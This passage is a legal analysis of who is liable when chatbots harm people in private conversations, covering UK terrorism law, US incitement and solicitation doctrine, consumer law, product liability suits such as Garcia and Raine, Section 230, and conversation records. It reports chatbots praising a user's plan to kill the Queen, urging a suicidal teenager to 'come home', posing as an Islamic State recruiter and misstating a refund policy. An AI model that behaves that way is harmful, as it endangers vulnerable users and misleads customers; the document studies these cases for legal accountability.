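Hall's interest in chatbots comes partly from trying Character.AI, where users can create characters and talk to those made by other people. He posed as an ordinary member of the public and spoke to several characters. One, described as a senior leader of Islamic State, tried to recruit him, according to LBC's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots* (2024). Hall noted that the site's terms prohibited users from submitting terrorist content but did not mention content that its bots generated. The company replied that it forbade extremism and that its products should never encourage users to harm others. Hall's test, now almost three years old, shows that such a character was available to the public at the time, but not how often users came across one.

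Hall wrote that "only human beings can commit terrorism offences", and he found it hard to identify a person who could be legally responsible for the chatbot's words. According to TechInformed's *UK terrorism tsar calls for laws to tackle AI chatbot radicalisation*, he looked to both the users who help radicalise others through chatbots and the companies that host the chatbots.

Hall (2025), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, an annual report to Parliament, considered seven kinds of terrorist harm that generative AI might cause and called chatbot radicalisation "the most difficult problem". He also examined the Online Safety Act, under which the relevant state of mind for content produced by a bot is that of the person "who may be assumed to control the bot". The Act doesn't define control, and Ofcom's draft guidance treated bots as simple tools that post what somebody has programmed. That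 approach works for a spam account, but on Character.AI the person in control could be the user who wrote the character, someone at the company that runs the model, or the person whose messages steered the conversation.

Hall recommended that the government consider a new offence based on racial hatred. John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI* describes it as a ban on creating or possessing computer programs designed to stir up racial or religious hatred. The number of people the program addressed would not matter, because the crime would be complete before it had addressed anyone. Prosecutors would also not have to identify an author for each sentence. But the offence would apply only if somebody had designed the program to stir up such hatred.

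Many risky conversations will involve chatbots that were not designed to promote hatred or terrorism. Hall's report also warns of "a shoal of susceptible loners", including children, who might be vulnerable to one-to-one radicalisation. GNET, an academic network that studies extremism and technology, distinguishes this danger from that of chatbots built to recruit terrorists, and thinks it may be more likely in the near term. A ban on hate programs would not cover an ordinary companion app that agrees with whatever a lonely user proposes.

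### What the UK has done since

The Online Safety Act already covers some chatbots, but two ministers acknowledged in March that it applies unevenly (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). A chatbot can fall under the Act if it works as a search service or lets users share content. One that answers only from its own model and has no sharing remains unregulated. Ofcom might therefore have power over only one of two chatbots that give a user the same dangerous answer.

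Ministers could close this gap for regulatory purposes under section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received royal assent on 29 April. The section lets them amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. They can extend Ofcom's terrorism notices to AI services and change almost any definition, including the provisions on bots, so they could remove the need for a public audience. They can also act against the use of AI services to commit or facilitate certain serious crimes, and a chatbot can help somebody plan an attack without publishing anything. The power does not extend to section 1 of the Terrorism Act, so the criminal offence would still require a public audience.

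The 2026 Act also creates new offences that target AI generators of child sexual abuse material and intimate images, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains. In the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Round 2* (2026), a note on the bill, Hall pointed out that the new power does not itself ban possessing or sharing AI tools designed to create illegal content. He also thought the power was too wide. Each House of Parliament can vote only once on the regulations and cannot amend them, and as the bill stood in March, ministers could in principle have used the power to create new crimes.

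On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on which AI services to cover and what to require of them. It closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations in Parliament later that year (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). Ofcom could then fine companies that breach their duties up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The department accepts that harm in private chatbot conversations is hard for parents and regulators to spot.

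### The American test for incitement

In 1964 Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, spoke at a rally on an Ohio farm and suggested that the Klan might have to take revenge on the government. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence, but the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. A prosecutor therefore has to prove intent, imminence and likelihood.

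All three elements of the test can be present with a single listener, for example if one man hands another a gun and tells him to shoot the person in front of them. These cases often involve crowds because a crowd can act before anyone has time to calm it down. Even with a crowd, the imminence requirement is strict. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), a protester told a crowd that they would take the street "later", and the court held that this was at most advocacy of illegal action at some indefinite future time.

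Someone in the United States who calls the Christchurch killer a hero would not meet this test, whether they said it privately or posted it for millions to read, because the praise is not directed at any imminent crime. The test differs from section 1 mainly in how closely the words must be tied to a crime, rather than in how large the audience must be.

Imminence would often be the weakest part of an incitement case involving a chatbot, because a conversation can build towards violence over weeks. The likelihood of violence could be easier to prove than it is for a speech, because the conversation log may show that the user already had a weapon, a target and a planned date when the chatbot encouraged him.

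### Crimes of private encouragement

Solicitation fits private encouragement better than incitement does. It means asking or encouraging someone to commit a specific crime, intending that they commit it. The offence is usually complete as soon as the speaker makes the request, even if the listener refuses, and the crime need not be imminent. For example, a woman who offers a man money to kill her husband next month is guilty once she makes the offer. The Supreme Court distinguished this kind of proposal from abstract advocacy in *United States v. Williams* (2008). In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Court upheld a federal ban on encouraging illegal immigration by interpreting the ban to cover only intentional solicitation and assistance.

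A person who intentionally helps or encourages a crime that then takes place can be liable for aiding and abetting it. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed relatives of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, even though the publisher had sold the book to the public. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book, a concession that a chatbot's provider would be very unlikely to make.

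English law has a similar offence in the Serious Crime Act 2007. It covers anyone who does something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime and intends to encourage or assist it. Encouraging one person is enough, and the crime need not take place. The audience requirement in section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006 therefore limits only that offence, which is unusually wide because it covers general praise for terrorism and doesn't require the speaker to have a particular crime in mind.

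Suicide is not a crime, so someone who encourages it is not soliciting a crime. Many American states, however, have laws against assisting suicide. The defendant in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a Minnesota nurse named William Melchert-Dinkel, posed online as a suicidal young woman and made false suicide pacts with people he met. Mark Drybrough in England and Nadia Kajouji in Canada took their own lives after corresponding with him.

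Minnesota law prohibited advising, encouraging or assisting a suicide. The state's supreme court struck out "advising" and "encouraging" because those words could cover people who merely express an opinion or offer support. It upheld the ban on assisting and held that speech alone can count as assistance if it gives a particular person what they need to carry out the suicide. A trial judge later convicted the defendant, Melchert-Dinkel, of assisting the suicide of Drybrough, to whom he had sent instructions. Under this ruling, a person who privately tells someone that suicide is a good idea has a constitutional defence, but a person who explains how to do it does not.

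Massachusetts has no such statute, but in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019) its highest court upheld Michelle Carter's conviction for involuntary manslaughter. Carter was 17 when she urged her 18-year-old boyfriend, Conrad Roy, to kill himself. He began the attempt in his truck, became frightened and got out. The trial judge found that Carter told him by phone to get back in and then did nothing to summon help. Prosecutors had to prove that her wanton or reckless conduct caused his death, but not that she wanted him dead. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect her words.

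*Carter* would be the more useful precedent for a prosecutor in a chatbot case, because recklessness can be enough and encouragement without instructions can count. But the court relied on Roy's vulnerability, on sustained pressure from someone he trusted, and on an order given at the decisive moment. A court in another state might prefer Minnesota's approach. The Massachusetts court has also made it hard to convict companies of this crime. In *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America* (2010), it held that at least one employee must be individually guilty, so prosecutors can't add together what several employees knew and did.

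The evidence in both cases was fragile. Nobody recorded Carter's phone call, and the prosecution relied heavily on a message in which she later described it to a friend. Police learned of Melchert-Dinkel largely through Celia Blay, a retired English teacher, who collected accounts from people who had met the same persona online. A chatbot provider's log would be better evidence, but the chatbot's users might have no shared persona by which to connect their accounts.

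### The case of Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. Earlier that month he had created a companion called Sarai on Replika, an app that offers AI friends and romantic partners, and exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it. The chatbot replied that it was impressed when he wrote that he was an assassin, and called it wise when he said his purpose was to kill the Queen. The technology news site DIGIT reported that he received a nine-year sentence in October 2023 for offences that included treason. In 2025 GNET described his as the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping a person to radicalise himself towards political violence. Most of the other cases it listed involved people who used AI to plan attacks.

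If Sarai had been a woman in another town who meant what she wrote, an English prosecutor could have charged her with intentionally encouraging murder, even though section 1 would not have covered her private messages. An American prosecutor in a similar case could consider solicitation, although the woman would no doubt argue that Chail proposed the crime and she only approved of it.

The lack of a human speaker is a much greater obstacle, because the law cannot treat a language model as having a guilty mind. A prosecutor would have to find a person who intended to encourage the attack or, for some offences, knowingly took the risk. Since June 2026, under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act, a British organisation commits an offence if one of its senior managers commits it while acting within their authority. That makes companies easier to convict, but the prosecutor must still show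 that a manager committed the offence. The Online Safety Act's phrase about the person assumed to control a bot might not help either, because Chail had created Sarai and so could be said to have controlled the bot that encouraged him.

Chail also raised the assassination himself and looked for approval. That would not excuse a human friend, because a person who says "do it" to someone seeking courage is still encouraging him. Neither section 1 nor the 2007 Act requires proof that the words changed anybody's mind. Chail's search for approval matters more where a prosecutor has to prove causation, as in *Carter*. Earlier in 2021, before he created Sarai, he had applied for jobs that might have brought him close to the royal family, so he might have gone to Windsor without the encouragement.

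His request also makes it harder to infer the company's intentions, since his own messages explain the chatbot's replies at least as well as any corporate purpose does. But a company that knows its product tends to agree with whatever users propose can foresee that some users will propose violence. That is an argument for carelessness, perhaps for recklessness, but not for intent. Failure to warn the police would be a separate complaint, like the one in the claims over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

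### The free speech objection

Macdonald and Hall summarise scholarship that already considers the section 1 offence too broad and vague, especially because it covers indirect encouragement and reckless speakers. Critics fear it deters lawful speech, particularly among ethnic minorities. Without the audience requirement, the offence could reach an angry remark at a family dinner. Providers facing prosecution would probably make their chatbots refuse to discuss political violence at all. A novelist would lose a research tool, and a teenager troubled by an extremist video would lose a place to ask about it. The authorities would also have to inspect private conversations to enforce such a law.

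Solicitation and the 2007 Act partly answer this objection. They apply without a public audience but require an intention connected to a crime, so a person can still hold and share repugnant opinions. A legislature that wants to cover private encouragement can keep that requirement.

Supporters of wider laws can also question whether the usual case for tolerating dangerous speech applies to chatbots. Justice Louis Brandeis argued in *Whitney v. California* (1927) that if there is time to expose bad ideas through discussion, the remedy is more speech. In a private conversation with a chatbot, nobody else is present to offer it. This argument has some force, but it also applies to a person reading a pamphlet alone, and a chatbot's user can always ask somebody else. A stronger distinction is that a chatbot, unlike a pamphlet, can adapt to its user's replies over weeks. Hall complains in *Round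 2* that lawyers have done little to work out how freedom of expression applies online, and that "free speech absolutism" sometimes shapes the debate.

An offence of deliberately building a chatbot to recruit terrorists would threaten little legitimate speech, but it would not have covered Sarai, because nobody seems to have designed that companion to promote assassination. In a case like Chail's, it makes more sense to ask whether the company took enough care over how its product responds to a user who announces a plan to kill. Britain could require such care through the regulations due in 2027. In the United States, the question is more likely to come up in civil lawsuits, where much depends on whether the court treats a chatbot's output as a product or as speech.

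## Do consumer and product liability laws reach harm done one conversation at a time?

Consumer law often protects a single customer who received false information in private. In the European Union, a regulator can fine a company for misinforming one person. Product liability law doesn't require a public statement either, since it concerns whether a product is safe. The main difficulty is enforcement. Regulators usually find deceptive claims by looking at advertisements, and lawyers struggle to combine thousands of small claims when every customer read a different text.

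### A refund promise to one passenger

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew and applied for the refund within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused it.

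In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it was careless in making it, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. None of these requirements depends on how many people saw the statement.

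Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The link to the correct policy did not excuse the airline, he said, because customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another.

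Moffatt had no lawyer but did have unusually good evidence: a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and an email in which an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline produced neither the contract terms it relied on nor any evidence of the correct fare, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts. The legal academic Steve Hedley called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial in a mailing list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024). The ruling is also more useful against an airline than against a company like OpenAI. Rivers found a duty of care because Air Canada was selling Moffatt a ticket. If Moffatt had asked ChatGPT about the fare, OpenAI would have had no part in the sale, and a court would have needed another reason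 to impose the duty.

### One misinformed customer in EU law

In 2010 a Hungarian cable television subscriber, Mr Szabó, wanted his contract to end on the last day he had paid for. The company, UPC, told him that his latest bill ran to 10 February 2011, when it ran to 10 January. He cancelled from the later date and had to pay two providers for the same period, which cost him an extra 5,243 forints, roughly 20 euros. The consumer protection inspectorate fined UPC 25,000 forints. A Budapest court then overturned the fine, partly because it thought that a clerical error affecting one client could not be a commercial "practice".

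In *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that view. Lexgo's *ECJ further extends scope of Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* points out that the court also departed from the opinion of its Advocate General, a legal adviser whose opinions are not binding. The directive prohibits false information that is likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. The court found nothing in it that required repetition or a second victim. If customers had to show that the same company had harmed other people, they would need evidence that is "extremely difficult" to get.

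UPC's lack of intent made no difference, nor did the small loss or the possibility of Szabó finding the right date elsewhere. National authorities can still consider how often a practice occurs when they set the penalty.

A provider whose chatbot gave a subscriber the wrong cancellation date would be in much the same position as UPC. Other answers are harder to fit into the directive, because a commercial practice must be directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. A false answer about a rash doesn't promote anything, though a lawyer could argue that the answer is itself the service the user pays for. The connection would be much clearer if the chatbot recommended a cream and the provider earned a commission on it.

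Somebody also has to notice the error. Szabó learned of the one in his case when UPC sent him a demand for money, but most wrong answers from a chatbot don't lead to a bill that would reveal them.

### The American test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US federal consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone believed the claim.

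Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether anyone at the company can read her messages. It wrongly says no, and she tells it about her depression. The answer is a claim about the provider's own service, and it is probably material because many people would write less if they knew that staff might read it. The provider would argue that a reasonable user would have checked its privacy policy. That is a weak defense when the user asked directly and got a direct answer, and the FTC has long held that fine print doesn't cure a misleading claim.

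The FTC would have more trouble showing what happened to other users. Everyone who sees a newspaper advertisement sees the same words, so an official can read it and judge its effect on a typical reader. Officials can pose as chatbot users, but the answers they get will depend on their phrasing, the account's history and chance. If three test accounts in a hundred are falsely promised confidentiality, the provider will say that the typical user is told the truth. The FTC's 1983 statement on deception treats a practice as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. But the FTC had in mind a single claim that people understand differently, whereas chatbot users would receive different claims.

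The law also requires that an FTC case serve the public interest. In *FTC v. Klesner* (1929), the Supreme Court threw out a case about two rival window-shade businesses because it was essentially a private quarrel. But the Court also recognised that losses too small for anyone to sue over can together become a matter of public concern. A common chatbot error could meet that standard, but the FTC would first have to learn that it was common. The agency can order companies to supply information, as it did with seven chatbot companies in 2025.

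Regulators often find it easier to start from what a company says in public. In 2025 the FTC finalised a settlement with DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", and the company paid $193,000. The FTC relied on the advertising and on the company's failure to test whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, so it didn't have to reconstruct any customer's conversation. The privacy group EPIC and several former federal officials have published a guide recommending that regulators use the same powers against deceptive claims about a chatbot's safety or capabilities. For example, a regulator can see an advertisement that calls a companion app safe for teenagers, even though the dangerous conversations are private.

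The FTC can also call a practice unfair without identifying a false statement. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Small harms to many people can add up to a substantial injury, so the agency would again need to know how many people were harmed.

### Why class actions are difficult

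Suppose a chatbot tells thousands of people the wrong deadline for a tax form, and each pays a $40 penalty. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $40. Class actions exist for this situation because they can combine everyone's losses into one case that is worth a law firm's time.

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court held that people can sue as a class only if their claims share a question whose answer resolves an issue central to all of the claims at once. A class can fail if its members were told different things. In *Moore v. PaineWebber* (2002), customers said that brokers had misrepresented life insurance policies as retirement plans. A federal appeals court refused to let them sue as a class because they had not shown that the brokers' sales pitches were materially uniform.

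A provider could say the same about its chatbot, which follows no script and writes a new answer each time. The users' lawyers would reply that every answer came from the same model under the same instructions, which is closer to a common script than anything PaineWebber's brokers had. That reply is strong on whether the provider built the system carelessly, but weaker on whether a particular user received the wrong deadline, believed it and would otherwise have filed on time. Some users will have asked about a different form, and others would have filed late anyway.

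Companies can also use their terms of service to prevent class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying about $30 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. The Supreme Court enforced a contract that required customers to use private arbitration instead of court and barred them from combining their claims.

### From the answer to the design

The cost of suing is less of an obstacle when someone has died, because a single claim may be worth millions of dollars. Most American lawsuits over such deaths rely on product liability, which can require a manufacturer to pay for injuries from a defective product even if the company was not careless.

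A product's design can be defective under one test if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and under another if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, courts consider whether the manufacturer could have used a safer alternative. California allows both tests, and under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger it knew of or could have discovered.

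In a defamation case, the plaintiff has to identify a false statement and somebody who read it. A family suing over a death can instead challenge the chatbot's design, arguing that the company should have checked users' ages, ended conversations about suicide or made the chatbot less eager to agree. Their evidence would include internal tests, earlier complaints and safer versions that the company rejected. They still need the conversation to connect the design to the death, but it doesn't matter that only one person saw it. Differences between users' conversations also matter less, because everyone used the same design.

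Before applying product liability law, a court must accept that a chatbot is a product. Judges developed this law for cars, drugs and machinery, as McGuireWoods' *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?* (2026) explains, and a note from a University of Minnesota law journal, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), adds that courts have often treated software as a service. Legislators could settle the question, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and helps injured people obtain evidence. In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. EPIC and two other groups are promoting a model state bill on the principle that chatbots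 are "products, not people".

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to a Character.AI chatbot based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In their last exchange, he asked what would happen if he said he could come home right now, and the chatbot replied "please do my sweet king". He killed himself moments later. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

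On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the case continue. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She accepted that Character.AI could be a product and that the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care. She also let Garcia pursue Google, both as the maker of a component of the app and for allegedly aiding Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Rinkerman (2026) goes through the ruling point by point in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*.

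Conway allowed the product claims only so far as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. A missing age check is a defect in the app. Sewell's final exchange is harder to classify, because the chatbot's words hurt him. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. That reasoning is enough at an early stage, but at trial Garcia would have had to prove that a proper age check or some other change would have prevented her son's death.

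Garcia's claim for failure to warn also survived. This claim has less to do with speech, because it concerns what the company should have told parents and children before they used the app. But a company can only warn about dangers it knows of or could discover, so Garcia would have needed evidence of what Character Technologies knew about children's use of its characters.

No jury heard that evidence. Character.AI agreed to settle several cases, including Garcia's, according to the *January 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2026) from Tech Justice Law, which helped bring Garcia's suit. In July 2025, Conway had already refused to let the defendants appeal the free speech question early. Her earlier ruling is therefore a prominent first opinion that no higher court has reviewed.

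### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

They also say that OpenAI had a safer design available. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, the company already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in the same way for conversations about self-harm. This is a good argument under the risk-benefit test, because OpenAI can hardly say it had no means of stopping a conversation. It could still say that stopping is the wrong response, since a suicidal teenager may have nobody else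 to talk to that night.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Much of the failure-to-warn claim will depend on whether the company knew this before April, while Adam was still using ChatGPT.

In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. One judge handles the shared preliminary questions, but each family keeps its own claim, so this is not a class action. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) relays a breakdown of eight of the cases from the lawyers who asked for coordination. Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged between 16 and 48.

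The litigation is still at an early stage. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law announced three more suits, which it expects to join these cases. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose family says philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. The other two plaintiffs are alive and say ChatGPT made them psychotic.

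A related case, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, is in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause it because of a similar suit in state court, and he refused in April 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). He doubted that the state case would resolve every issue, but he did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or its output is speech.

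### Suits by state attorneys general

A state attorney general can collect complaints from the public and demand documents from the company, so the office is better placed than any one user to find a pattern. It can also bring a case without finding an injured client who is willing to sue or persuading a judge that thousands of users form a class. Users' agreements to arbitrate generally don't bind the state.

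Kentucky sued Character Technologies in early 2026 for unfair, false, misleading or deceptive acts (Frances and Pierre, 2026). On 1 June Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging deceptive practices and harm to Floridians. His office called it the first state lawsuit against the company. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects other plaintiffs to model their cases on the complaint and lawmakers to treat it as a list of things they might prohibit, whether or not Florida wins.

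Uthmeier has also asked for a new law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its answer to the suit, the company said that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company can also draw on an old rule under which courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between someone else's negligence and the death.

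The Raines don't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause. In California, they generally need to show only that a defect was a substantial factor in the death, which is possible even if the person was already at risk. The 100 referrals could help OpenAI, because they show that ChatGPT repeatedly offered help, or the Raines, because they show that OpenAI's system repeatedly detected the danger and still continued the conversation.

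Evidence about other users can't settle whether ChatGPT caused the death in *Raine*, so a jury will have to decide from the boy's conversations and the rest of his life. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) treat the known deaths as warnings of how companion chatbots could plausibly cause serious harm, not as proof of a general causal link. They also think such deaths are under-reported, because coroners rarely record whether someone had been talking to an AI. But OpenAI's estimate implies that more than a million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week, and in a group that large, some would kill themselves even if the chatbot had no effect.

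### Is the user responsible?

OpenAI also pleaded that Adam had misused ChatGPT. Its terms required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited bypassing its safeguards. A misuse defence has worked in suicide cases before. In *Daniell v. Ford Motor Co.* (1984), a woman shut herself in the boot of her car intending to die there, changed her mind and could not get out. A federal court held that Ford had no duty to design for that use.

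But misuse generally defeats a product claim only when the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Few buyers use a car boot as Daniell did. OpenAI, however, knew that some of its users were suicidal, so it wrote safety rules for them. A court that finds the user partly at fault can reduce the damages without dismissing the claim. It would also expect less care from a distressed 16-year-old than from an adult.

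OpenAI has a better argument when the user harms somebody else. After a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, a victim's widow and others sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him or helped him plan the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In a later motion, it also argued that a chatbot's provider is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product at all, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The strength of the first reply depends on what the gunman wrote. A question about a campus timetable would be a warning if it followed weeks of talk about killing students, but it reveals very little on its own.

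### Is the output protected speech?

Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that the First Amendment barred the whole case. It compared its characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games, which the Supreme Court has treated as protected expression. Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage" (quoted in Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*). But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech.

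FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from a free speech group, calls the analysis in that part of the ruling cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that Conway was wrong. These criticisms have some merit, because people read and respond to a chatbot's answers as language, and a rule that the First Amendment doesn't apply would let a government punish chatbot output that criticises it.

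Treating a chatbot's output as speech wouldn't end the lawsuits, though, because speakers can be liable for defamation, fraud and some kinds of careless advice. A court could also separate the expressive parts of a chatbot from the rest. A duty to check a user's age has little to do with any opinion the chatbot expresses, but a duty to end conversations that encourage suicide is harder to defend because applying it requires looking at the content of the conversation.

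Wrong advice is harder still to treat as a design fault. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court rejected their claims against the publisher, partly on First Amendment grounds, and held that product liability law covers physical objects rather than ideas. But it suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do. A Florida pastor's suit may test whether a chatbot's advice is more like the encyclopedia or the software. He says that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. OpenAI can argue that he relied on information, as the mushroom pickers did, and he can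 reply that the encyclopedia gave every reader the same text, while ChatGPT answered his questions about his own symptoms.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies*, Volokh suggests extending his notice-and-blocking proposal to false medical information, such as an invented quotation from a reputable medical source. That would be consistent with *Winter*, which did not rule out claims of intentional or malicious misrepresentation.

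The free speech defence is also before the federal court in the Florida State University cases. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the widow's argument that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct.

### Does Section 230 protect the provider?

Section 230 protects a provider only for information "provided by another information content provider", and it defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A chatbot's provider could argue that its system merely rearranges what other people wrote on the web, in response to what the user typed. But neither Sewell Setzer nor anyone on the web wrote the sentence that asked him to come home. The provider would have a better case if its chatbot copied a passage word for word from someone's website. On Character.AI, section 230 might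 also cover a character description that one user wrote and others read, but it would not cover the replies the model generates from that description.

Design claims can avoid section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast before a fatal crash. A federal appeals court let the case proceed because the duty to make a reasonably safe product is different from a publisher's duty to check what it publishes.

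A provider will also find it awkward to argue in one case that a chatbot's answers are its own protected speech and in another that somebody else provided them. TikTok faced a similar problem in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after the app recommended videos of a "blackout challenge". The appeals court reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression under the First Amendment, section 230 does not protect them.

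## How can an injured person or their family get the record of the conversation?

A living user can usually download the conversation from their own account. If the user has died, the family may have to get it from the provider, and a person the chatbot spoke about has no account to search. The family and that person can each sue and demand the log, but they may need to know some of its contents before they can bring a convincing claim.

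### Who holds what

The user's account contains the visible conversation, and a phone or laptop may also hold screenshots. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, ChatGPT users can export their history through the account settings or formally request their personal data, and OpenAI checks the identity of anyone who makes a formal request. An export is better evidence than screenshots, which are easy to crop or fake and rarely cover weeks of conversation.

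The provider has its own copy of the conversation and can link it to the account holder. OpenAI's European privacy policy lists names, contact details, dates of birth and payment information among the data the company collects. A date of birth could be important evidence for a family arguing that the company knew its user was a child.

The provider also holds internal data that users never see, such as scores from automated safety checks, reviewers' notes and decisions to suspend an account. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Checking this requires the internal data, because the transcript doesn't record how the systems classified his messages at the time.

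Providers delete much of this material on a schedule. The table gives the retention periods in three companies' consumer policies as of late 2025. Companies revise these policies often, and all three allow longer storage for legal or safety reasons.

| | Saved chats | Chats the user deletes | Temporary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes them | Gone within 30 days | Up to 30 days |
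| Claude (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes them | Gone within 30 days | Usually 30 days |
| Gemini (Google) | 18 months, unless the user picks another period | Usually gone in about two months | Up to 72 hours |

Anthropic's policy allowed it to keep a conversation that broke its rules for up to two years, and the conversation's safety scores for up to seven. Years after the company deleted a conversation, a family might therefore still learn that a system had rated it as dangerous.

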